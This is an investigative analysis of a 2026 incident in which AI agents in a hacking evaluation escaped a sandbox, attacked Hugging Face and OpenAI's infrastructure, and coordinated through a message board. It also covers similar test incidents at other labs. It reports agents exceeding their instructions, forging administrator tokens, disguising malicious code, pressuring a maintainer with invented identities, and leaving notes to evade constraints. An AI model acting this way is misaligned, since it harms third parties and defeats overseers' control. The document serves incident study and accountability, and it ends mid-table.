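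But Woodward was speaking five weeks before the August reports, and his claim that the system did what it was asked to do has not held up well. The agents had instructions to use one flaw in one program, knew that the attack was outside those instructions, and in some cases gave up their own chance of passing to help agents with other tasks. An agent that was merely pursuing its assigned score too hard would not have given up its chance of passing. Hobbhahn's narrower use of "rogue" describes the July agents better than Woodward's denial does.

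Cotra's comparison is strongest on the scale of the cooperation and how readily agents joined, both of which the investigators observed directly. She makes clear that "more than halfway" is a personal impression, and nobody has a way to measure it. Her forecast also depends on agents wanting to stay hidden from people, and the July transcripts contain little evidence of that. They do show agents learning from one another within hours and accepting the board's authority over their instructions. A group with a worse aim could behave in the same ways, so her warning does not depend on the July agents having had such an aim.

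## Detection and emergency response at OpenAI

OpenAI found out on 20 July that its models had probably broken into Hugging Face, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI's responders learned of the connection by chance, when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials while cleaning up an attack on OpenAI's own systems.

Nearly everything known about this period comes from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure or the company's response, because both were outside their remit. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and says CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings.

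### The enquiry of 17 July

Hugging Face published its disclosure on Thursday 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected any of OpenAI's data. Many other customers presumably did the same, and nothing in OpenAI's reports suggests that anyone at OpenAI suspected its own models yet.

The attacker described in Hugging Face's disclosure, a swarm of short-lived sandboxes active over a weekend, resembled the hacking test that OpenAI had been running that same weekend. Twelve days before the enquiry, OpenAI's responders had also found that agents had taken over the package cache. Someone who knew both facts might have wondered whether the test and the attack were connected. But OpenAI believed it had repaired the cache and that the agents therefore had no route to the internet, which they would have needed to attack another company. That belief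 had been false since 8 July, and OpenAI describes no test of it between the repair and the next alert.

The two companies may also have missed a chance to compare evidence on 17 July. Hugging Face's investigation found the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's package cache. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it or whether an outsider would have recognised it as OpenAI's. If Hugging Face already had the name, asking about the attacker's traces rather than OpenAI's data could have linked the attack to OpenAI before the worst of the damage to OpenAI's own systems. Early the following week, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* still reported that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack.

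### What the alert of 19 July caught

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests in OpenAI's cloud systems, involving roles that belonged to the package cache. A role is an identity that a cloud system gives to a program, with a list of what the program may do. A package cache normally makes only a few kinds of identity request, so unusual ones stand out. It routinely fetches material from outside, which may be why the agents' web traffic through it had gone uninvestigated since 8 July. OpenAI does not explain why the two were treated differently.

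The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI, and at first nobody had reason to connect it with Hugging Face. Agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal networks on 13 July. That morning they ran their own code on the cache server and stole its signing key, which the server uses to mark access tokens as genuine. Anyone with this key can forge a token for any user, including an administrator.

Agents gained much wider access in two ways on 19 July. Some used a flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from a cache container and take control of the machine running it. Unlike the zero-days that agents had used against the cache, this recent flaw was already public, so a quick enough update might have closed it. In a separate evaluation run, agents using a different internal model found the stolen signing key among material that earlier agents had left in the cache, and used it to regain administrator access.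 The model came from the same family as Astra, but OpenAI describes it as distinct, with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

Agents then gained full administrative control of a cluster that supported OpenAI's research virtual machines. They also read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys. These included master keys for the package cache and credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI mentions no attempt to use the sensor credentials, but an intruder who holds them might be able to interfere with the defenders' monitoring of the network. Agents also created gateways that may have exposed a small part of the research environment to traffic from the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products.

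It is not entirely clear which agents read the secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the cloud access to the kernel flaw and describes the other model's run separately. OpenAI's report describes the cloud access immediately after the other model's run, suggesting that the run led to it. The report's table of events puts the reading of the secrets at 14:43, more than an hour before agents gained control of the cache's host machine. This order slightly favours OpenAI's version, but the table does not identify the model involved in either event.

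Most of the recorded damage came after the alert. Agents read the secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes later and gained control of the host machine nearly four hours after the alert. At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account on the cache. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI does not say what responders did in between. They had to work out that the activity came from ExploitGym, and an alert about the cache's own roles would not have been enough to identify which of many runs was responsible. But if responders had stopped the agents within 30 minutes, the limit OpenAI has since set for some severe alerts, the agents would not have had time to read the secrets.

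During the same hours, agents took over parts of the test. At 17:00, one replaced the programs that agents used to connect to a live CyberGym target. Agents had been trying to do something similar since 9 July, when they planted a false target image in the cache. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent captured a flag by exploiting a memory flaw, which OpenAI records as a solution to the intended challenge. OpenAI doesn't say whether this was the target that agents had tampered with. If it was, the result would be weak evidence of what the model could do under the test's rules.

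### How one run's leftovers endangered the next

Anything an agent saves in a sandbox should disappear when its run ends, but the package cache kept its contents. Agents involved in the earlier activity had left the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens in parts of the cache that users could read without logging in.

The agents that stole the key had needed skill or luck to find a previously unknown flaw in the cache, but the agents that later found this material could use it without finding a flaw themselves. Testing a different model therefore gave OpenAI little protection, because a weaker model, or one less inclined to search for new flaws, could have used the same files if it had been willing to.

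A stolen signing key is especially dangerous because it works until the server's owner replaces it. An intruder usually has to keep a hidden program or an account in place to return later. As OpenAI points out, these agents didn't need a hidden program because they could forge a new administrator credential at any time. Even if OpenAI had stopped every run on 13 July, the key would have kept working until OpenAI noticed the theft and changed the key, and it did neither before 19 July.

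Leftovers also make the test less informative, because a laboratory that tests a second model in an environment the first has altered can't easily tell what the second would have done alone. OpenAI designed the sandboxes to separate agents running at the same time, but it also needed to separate agents running at different times. That would have required giving each evaluation a fresh cache, or at least clearing everything that agents had been able to write since the previous one.

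### How the two investigations met

After responders began stopping the evaluations, they looked into earlier ExploitGym runs and found that agents had stored a file from one run publicly at Organization 1, the container image host. OpenAI analyzed the file and found the user account that agents had been using for storage. It preserved the account's contents while arranging for the public files to be removed, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among them.

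OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Willison, who built his timeline from OpenAI's Black Hat talk, names this exchange as his favourite detail because OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the intrusion by offering what looked like a helpful warning.

Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package cache and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation. Together with the two shared credentials, these matches made coincidence very unlikely. The hostname was stronger evidence than the account because it identified a server inside OpenAI's research environment. The credentials alone did not prove that the companies were investigating the same attacker, because separate intruders can steal or find the same login.

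This discovery was possible only because the agents carelessly left the Hugging Face credentials in the account. If they had deleted them, OpenAI might still have traced the attack through its own logs, but probably later. Hugging Face might also have traced the hostname to OpenAI on its own.

### How late OpenAI was, and who stopped what

OpenAI gives the time of the first alert to the minute but only the date it recognised the connection, so the last column below is in calendar days.

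| Event | Time (UTC) | Delay until the alert on 19 July | Delay until recognition on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact with an outside website | 8 July, 00:06 | 11 days 12 hours | 12 days |
| First code run in the Modal customer's application | 9 July, 08:30 | 10 days 4 hours | 11 days |
| First server data taken from Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 8 days 7 hours | 9 days |
| Theft of the cache's signing key | 13 July, 08:46 | 6 days 3 hours | 7 days |

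OpenAI became aware of the breach nine days after server data was first stolen. Forlini describes the company as unaware until a week after the breach, which is right if the count starts on 13 July, when the intrusion ended.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, which ended both the intrusion and the agents' use of the Modal customer's container. The attack on OpenAI's infrastructure ended six days later, when OpenAI detected it. During those six days, the agents' route through the cache remained open. Many agents had stopped on 12 July, but nothing suggests that OpenAI stopped them because it had noticed the attack.

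OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems. However, the preceding paragraph could give the impression that OpenAI had discovered the break-in at Hugging Face. Directly after describing the break-in, it said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the activity inside OpenAI.

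OpenAI later tested whether monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have caught the attack sooner. It concluded that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The monitors did not run on these evaluations in July. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using its knowledge of this incident. The alert also might not have protected the Modal customer. The agents entered that customer's application nearly two days before they got data from Hugging Face's servers, so an alert "more than a day" before the breach could have come after they were already inside the application.

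### The emergency shutdown

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories in the cache that agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Agents had regained administrator rights only on 13 July, so they presumably created all 22 within a week. At 00:55, responders removed the account that an agent had created the previous afternoon, about eight hours earlier.

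These removals could not have ended the agents' access while the stolen signing key still worked. More importantly, OpenAI blocked the research containers from using the package cache and then removed the cache from that environment. This closed the agents' route to the internet, shut down the message board and left sandboxed agents with no server where they could use the key. On 5 July, by contrast, OpenAI had a rebuilt cache running within six hours.

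OpenAI took broader measures on the same day:

- It blocked ExploitGym from starting and removed it from the list of available evaluations.
- It initially denied research containers all outbound network access, and deleted their private links to WebCache.
- It required every research container to run inside its own small virtual machine.
- It prevented the creation of new gateways open to the internet.

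OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that the company temporarily shut down the entire container service used for training. Engineers wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI does not say how many of the 956 secrets it replaced.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all jobs using the family of internal research models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted that model. The next day it shut down another, little-used checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family.

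The public statement may still have been accurate, because it concerned one model and the checkpoint could have been a different one. But the late discovery suggests OpenAI lacked a complete list of where these models were running. A company needs such a list before an emergency to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, since researchers may keep many versions and copies.

OpenAI also does not make clear what happened to the model that had exploited the leftovers. The model belonged to Astra's family, and OpenAI continued some training of Astra-class models after 20 July. Until 6 August, most of that training, measured by computing power, served to test the new safety and security measures.

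Training for other purposes slowed sharply. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never paused any AI development over safety concerns until then. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Another reason for caution was that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. However, OpenAI attributes the restrictions of 20 July to the discovery that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and dates the preliminary evidence about Astra to 7 August.

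OpenAI resumed some work under tighter controls but kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, 40 days after the alert, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

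## What was disclosed, corrected and withheld

OpenAI published its first account of the incident on 21 July, a day after it recognised its part in the attack and while staff were still shutting down research models. Over the next five weeks it corrected parts of that account and added a great deal. Hugging Face and reporters disclosed other details, sometimes before OpenAI did.

| Subject | OpenAI's post of 21 July | Later account | Date of the change |
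|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger model | A "pre-release model" | A research prototype never meant for release | 28 July |
| Route to the internet | Through the package cache, then from machine to machine | Through the package cache itself | 28 July |
| Contact between agents | Not mentioned | A message board, which about 1,200 agents used | 5 and 26 August |
| Earlier incidents | Not mentioned | Misuse of the cache from the spring onwards | 5 and 26 August |
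| Damage inside OpenAI | Movement through the research test environment | Administrator control of a research cluster | 5 and 26 August |
| What the agents wanted | Solutions to the test | Mainly information about the scorer, according to the outside investigators | 26 August |

### The July statements

The term "pre-release model" implied that customers would soon be using the system behind the attack. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August facts support this statement, but the update did not disclose that on 19 July a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major release, had used the stolen signing key inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not plan to release that model either.

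In the same update, OpenAI changed its account of the escape without acknowledging the change. The new account attributed the agents' internet access to a flaw in the package cache and left out their movement from machine to machine. OpenAI kept the original text below the update, so the page now carries both versions. In early August, OpenAI (2026) also promised on the page to publish a technical report "in the coming weeks", but the version that followed the report no longer includes that sentence. The deletion is harmless because OpenAI kept the promise, but anyone quoting the post has to specify a date. When lawyers in Alabama demanded OpenAI's records in August, they cited the post as it stood on 6 August.

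On 27 July, Bailey (2026) noted in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that OpenAI had not yet explained when it learned of the escape, which of the two companies alerted the other, how long the agents had been loose, and whether they had reached anyone else. OpenAI partly answered the last question the next day, when it disclosed the four accounts on four services. Full answers to the others came in August.

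Reporters had some of the answers earlier. On 24 July, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for a week. In a passage that Platformer reproduces, Reuters also described an agent that had left notes "apparently for future versions of itself" on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Reuters could not establish whether either was linked to the Hugging Face attack. The notes sound like the messages on the message board, but OpenAI later described those as meant for other agents. The claim about monitoring matches none of the 16 events in the timeline that OpenAI published with its August post.

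OpenAI did not name the four services in July. Press reports revealed Modal's part, and OpenAI's August report names Modal but still refers to the company that hosted the agents' stored files as "Organization 1". Wijk and colleagues left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used to find relevant transcripts, because those terms referred to outside services not yet publicly connected with the incident.

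Much of the July coverage described a single agent with one plan, and Reuters wrote of "the rogue agent". Hugging Face had described a swarm, but a single program directing many sandboxes could have produced the same traces. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have thought of their actions as cheating. The investigators' findings in August contradicted both the single-agent account and Fortune's suggestion.

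### The talk and the reports of August

At the Black Hat conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff disclosed the message board. They also revealed that the trouble had started during training in May and that agents had continued attacking OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The mention of training surprised some close followers of the case, including Willison, who at first wondered whether OpenAI had meant "evaluation". Three days after the talk, he suspected that training was the key to the incident, because training rewards a model for whatever works.

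OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter companion post on 26 August, and the two differ in places. OpenAI writes in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they "should have". Only the second wording is a plain admission of fault, and OpenAI does not explain the difference in either document.

The post and the report also differ on the escape. According to the post, the agents chained several new flaws to gain more access to OpenAI's infrastructure and reach the internet, which resembles the July version. The report treats the attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure as separate from the escape. The post is a summary and may be imprecise here. The report gives times for individual events and is more reliable where the two conflict.

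In her article on the August reports, Forlini points out that OpenAI's 37-page report contains no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat, and that its most specific example of a message is hypothetical. Hugging Face's account is a few pages shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems. Forlini's complaint about messages is fair to the report but less fair to OpenAI's publications as a whole, because the companion post quotes many messages and passages of reasoning.

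Forlini's other, more serious complaint is that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents and did not answer her question about it. Wijk and colleagues summarise the instructions, but outsiders need the prompt itself to test how much the wording mattered. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that it may have mattered a great deal, so the July prompt is among the most useful things the company could release.

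The record also contains little about what OpenAI's employees decided and why. OpenAI says its report covers only technical lessons and that a separate review of how it responds to alignment incidents is still under way. That review would presumably cover the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue.

Platformer similarly calls OpenAI's discussion minimal for the week from 13 to 19 July, when agents took control of a research cluster. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI lists the main steps and what the agents reached. But OpenAI publishes almost none of the agents' reasoning from that week, and no outsider has examined it.

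OpenAI kept finding cases after August. In July it had written of "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a notice could also concern a model that had bypassed a security control, or had slowed a website or otherwise harmed it. Even so, the July wording gave little indication of how many organisations OpenAI would have to contact.

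### How the outside investigation worked

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating this kind of incident, and the next day it agreed terms with OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent two days at OpenAI's offices, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

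The proposal is a convenient standard for comparison. The left-hand column below follows the summary in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
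| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

This was one of the narrower investigations METR had allowed for, which establish basic facts quickly. The parties agreed on seven questions. Six resemble questions in METR's proposal and concern the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The evidence about impossible tasks suggests this question was worth asking, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in it because a bad benchmark could reduce the company's share of the blame.

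Three of METR's questions were dropped: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. These questions matter most for predicting the next incident. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own inquiry or its planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

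OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that agents first gained administrator access to the package cache on the first date and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on the second. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, which may be why a summary by Greenblatt on Redwood's site, listed under Wijk and colleagues, gives the agreed period as 7 to 13 July, as Forlini does. Either way, accounts of the months in which the agents learned to use the cache, and of the later attack on OpenAI's systems, rely on what OpenAI has said.

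### How far the evidence can be trusted

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will overrepresent attackers. On the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a plain text search for the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

To check whether this larger set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had held back many transcripts, many of these messages would have had no author in the set. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts seemed to be missing a little activity, partly because containers had reset, and an unknown share seemed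 to have been cut off early. The investigators therefore estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board.

The extra visits prevented at least one mistake. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They didn't learn until the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the main organiser.

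Agents could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, because they had gained enough control of its systems the day before. The investigators saw no agent succeed in doing so, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. They thought tampering unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it.

Reading all the transcripts was the larger problem. Many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a short word), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol's agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made errors that the humans took some time to catch. One missed a lot of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

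Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, the first analysis did not explicitly call this deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have been too severe, because other agents had approved the plan.

Another problem was that Sol, which read the transcripts, had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that they could not rule out that Sol had lied or deliberately slanted its findings, and that reading transcripts full of cooperation between agents might have encouraged this. They noticed no instance of it but were not confident they would have. The report does not discuss whether they could have used another company's model as a check, which would have been an obvious precaution.

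These doubts affect some findings more than others. The count of about 1,200 agents on the board comes from a text search, so a biased reader could hardly have changed it. The agents' motives and the anecdotes about their conduct depend much more on Sol's judgement. If Sol was too charitable, the agents behaved worse than the report suggests. Sol may also have made them look more impressive and better organised than they were.

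### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI and the investigators both call the investigation independent, but several of its terms do not fit that description well. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied all the data and decided whether the investigators could return. It could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited them to 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, and they had to paraphrase the rest. A private version for the company had more than 100. OpenAI also removed part of the name an agent had given itself, citing intellectual property.

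OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge in a footnote that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh experience for OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that these concerns influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

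Some concerns about OpenAI's influence over the investigation have good answers. METR accepted the credits but no payment. The investigators marked the passages where redactions mattered, and they state at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI generally gave them the additional data they asked for, including over a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which companies rarely share. They also publicly disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, on the same day OpenAI published its own report. OpenAI probably would not have allowed this if it had full control of the text.

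The independent researchers seem to have reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI set most of the limits on what they could investigate. Anyone told only that the investigation was independent will overestimate how much of the incident the researchers checked.

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". It probably is one for speed and openness with raw material, since they were on site nine days after OpenAI made the connection. It would be a poor precedent if other companies concluded from it that the developer should set the dates and have the right to redact. A public body investigating a serious accident would not normally give the operator either power.

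OpenAI's relations with outside evaluators were under strain by the start of October. Duball relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood in the Hugging Face review. A spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The published accounts do not include details of the information involved, so readers cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. The dismissals are still likely to make the next contact more careful about what to share with evaluators, and the August investigation depended heavily on staff being forthcoming.

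At about the same time, OpenAI joined other AI companies in a non-binding framework, negotiated with the White House, that includes independent auditing.

### Reporting duties and official inquiries

Bailey wrote in July that the incident would not have triggered a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. He gave no legal reasoning and wrote before OpenAI disclosed the message board or the takeover of part of its research infrastructure, so a lawyer considering the facts disclosed by August might disagree. If he is right, those laws did not require OpenAI to report any of this, and the public knows much of it because Hugging Face chose to disclose the incident first and OpenAI was willing to follow.

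On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of records, protect whistleblowers, and stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them responsibly. They said OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy.

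The letter drew on press reports and OpenAI's early statements, and it is now dated. It describes a single agent trying to steal an answer key. It also accuses OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was secure. In its companion post, OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the incident, but gives no details of the tests. Both claims could be true, since testing can miss an unknown flaw in one part of an environment.

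The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further on 24 August, two days before the main reports, by announcing a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) is based on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and contains 16 requests. Several cover matters that OpenAI has left out of its public account, including the name of every employee who raised a concern about the safety of model testing, related documents, and evidence of all harm to anyone. If OpenAI's answers become public, they could fill some of the largest gaps in the record.

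California opened its own investigation in September, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced on 1 October that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models. Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks should be legally accountable, and that his office was determining whether OpenAI had failed in this way.

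Bonta has leverage over OpenAI that officials in most other states lack. He cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 in exchange for a binding agreement with security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. One commitment was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. It is unclear, and potentially important, whether that commitment covers a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

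Delaware, which also approved the restructuring, followed with an investigative subpoena, which Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI before anyone knew who was responsible. Duball also mentions press reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. That inquiry seems to extend well beyond this incident.

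## Other cybersecurity tests that reached real systems in 2026

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, and within a day it had found three break-ins. By 18 September, Meta and Google had confirmed similar cases, OpenAI had disclosed another of its own, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had caught agents attacking real people and organisations during a test. In each case a route to the internet was already open, so the agents did not have to break out of an isolated environment as OpenAI's had in the July failure.

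### The fictional company with a real domain

Every case except AISI's came from tests built by Irregular, the security company that also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent plays an attacker and must retrieve a secret from a simulated target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one in which the agent helps a malicious employee access a company's production database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name, and their usual check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. Irregular had also unintentionally given the environment internet access.

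Irregular gave the agents the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs they kept to those addresses. In a handful of runs, usually after hundreds of steps, they targeted the real domain. That domain did not follow several common security practices, so most leading models could easily exploit it.

An OpenAI model was among the attackers. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the testers had told its models they had no internet access. One model exploited a basic flaw in the real website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation, and then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI learned of this from Irregular on 29 July. OpenAI doesn't name the model or say when the attack happened.

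Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the same mistake in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions trying to break into the simulated target, without success, before it found the real company. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account. It also found users with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. This fits Irregular's statement that models from several customers attacked the same domain, so incidents at more than one laboratory may have involved the same poorly protected company.

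A Meta spokesperson said that the company's model Muse Spark had exploited a vulnerability at another company during cybersecurity testing, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (ABC7 San Francisco, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Mann adds in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed the other company's internal systems. Meta's statement doesn't describe the model's instructions or its reasoning.

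Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant laboratories in late July, so Google apparently knew for about seven weeks before confirming the incidents publicly. Irregular's account mentions one domain and a single occasion when a model strayed to a similarly named site, which is hard to reconcile with Google's confirmation that three companies were affected.

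### Anthropic's other three incidents

Irregular writes that all the later disclosures go back to one scenario. This may be true of the attacks on the shared domain, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits.

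The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. During the exercise, the agent read that someone at the target regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, Python's public package registry. After a long effort to open a PyPI account, which included looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, the agent published a malicious package under that name. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter that vendor's live database.

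In another incident, the test environment automatically shut down an agent's target after 24 hours. The agent, an internal research model, searched for the missing target and inferred that machines at neighbouring addresses were targets for other contestants. It broke into one of them and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of an error in Anthropic's software. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it entered a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended when its budget ran out.

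Anthropic first searched about 141,000 runs and missed this incident. Staff found it in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity testing, and found nothing else as severe. Two of the organisations in the first three incidents had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

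The Opus 4.7 runs had a direct internet connection, while the research model and the early Opus 4.6 got online through machines in the exercise that were themselves connected. This was transitive access, as with OpenAI's package cache. Such access is particularly easy to overlook in a hacking test, because the agent is allowed to take over its target and so gains any connections the target has.

### AISI's test with the internet switched on

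AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work roughly as a human attacker would. It also had the providers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions, however, were part of one agent's sustained effort.

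This agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

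According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. It didn't specify what they could do on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI doubts that this explains every case, because other agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

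One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs followed those directions. Sol picked up a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. These exchanges resembled the message board in OpenAI's package cache on a much smaller scale, but they took place through a public website, so isolating AISI's sandboxes from one another could not have prevented them.

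On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, whereas OpenAI's responders had needed more than five and a half hours on 19 July to begin stopping theirs. The activity at AISI had already been going on for up to three days, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

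AISI's test began four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic halted all its own cyber evaluations, though Anthropic had not yet made the halt public. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

### Whether it was all misconfiguration

The cases fall into three groups by cause.

| Cause | Tests | Route to the internet | How it came to light |
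|---|---|---|---|
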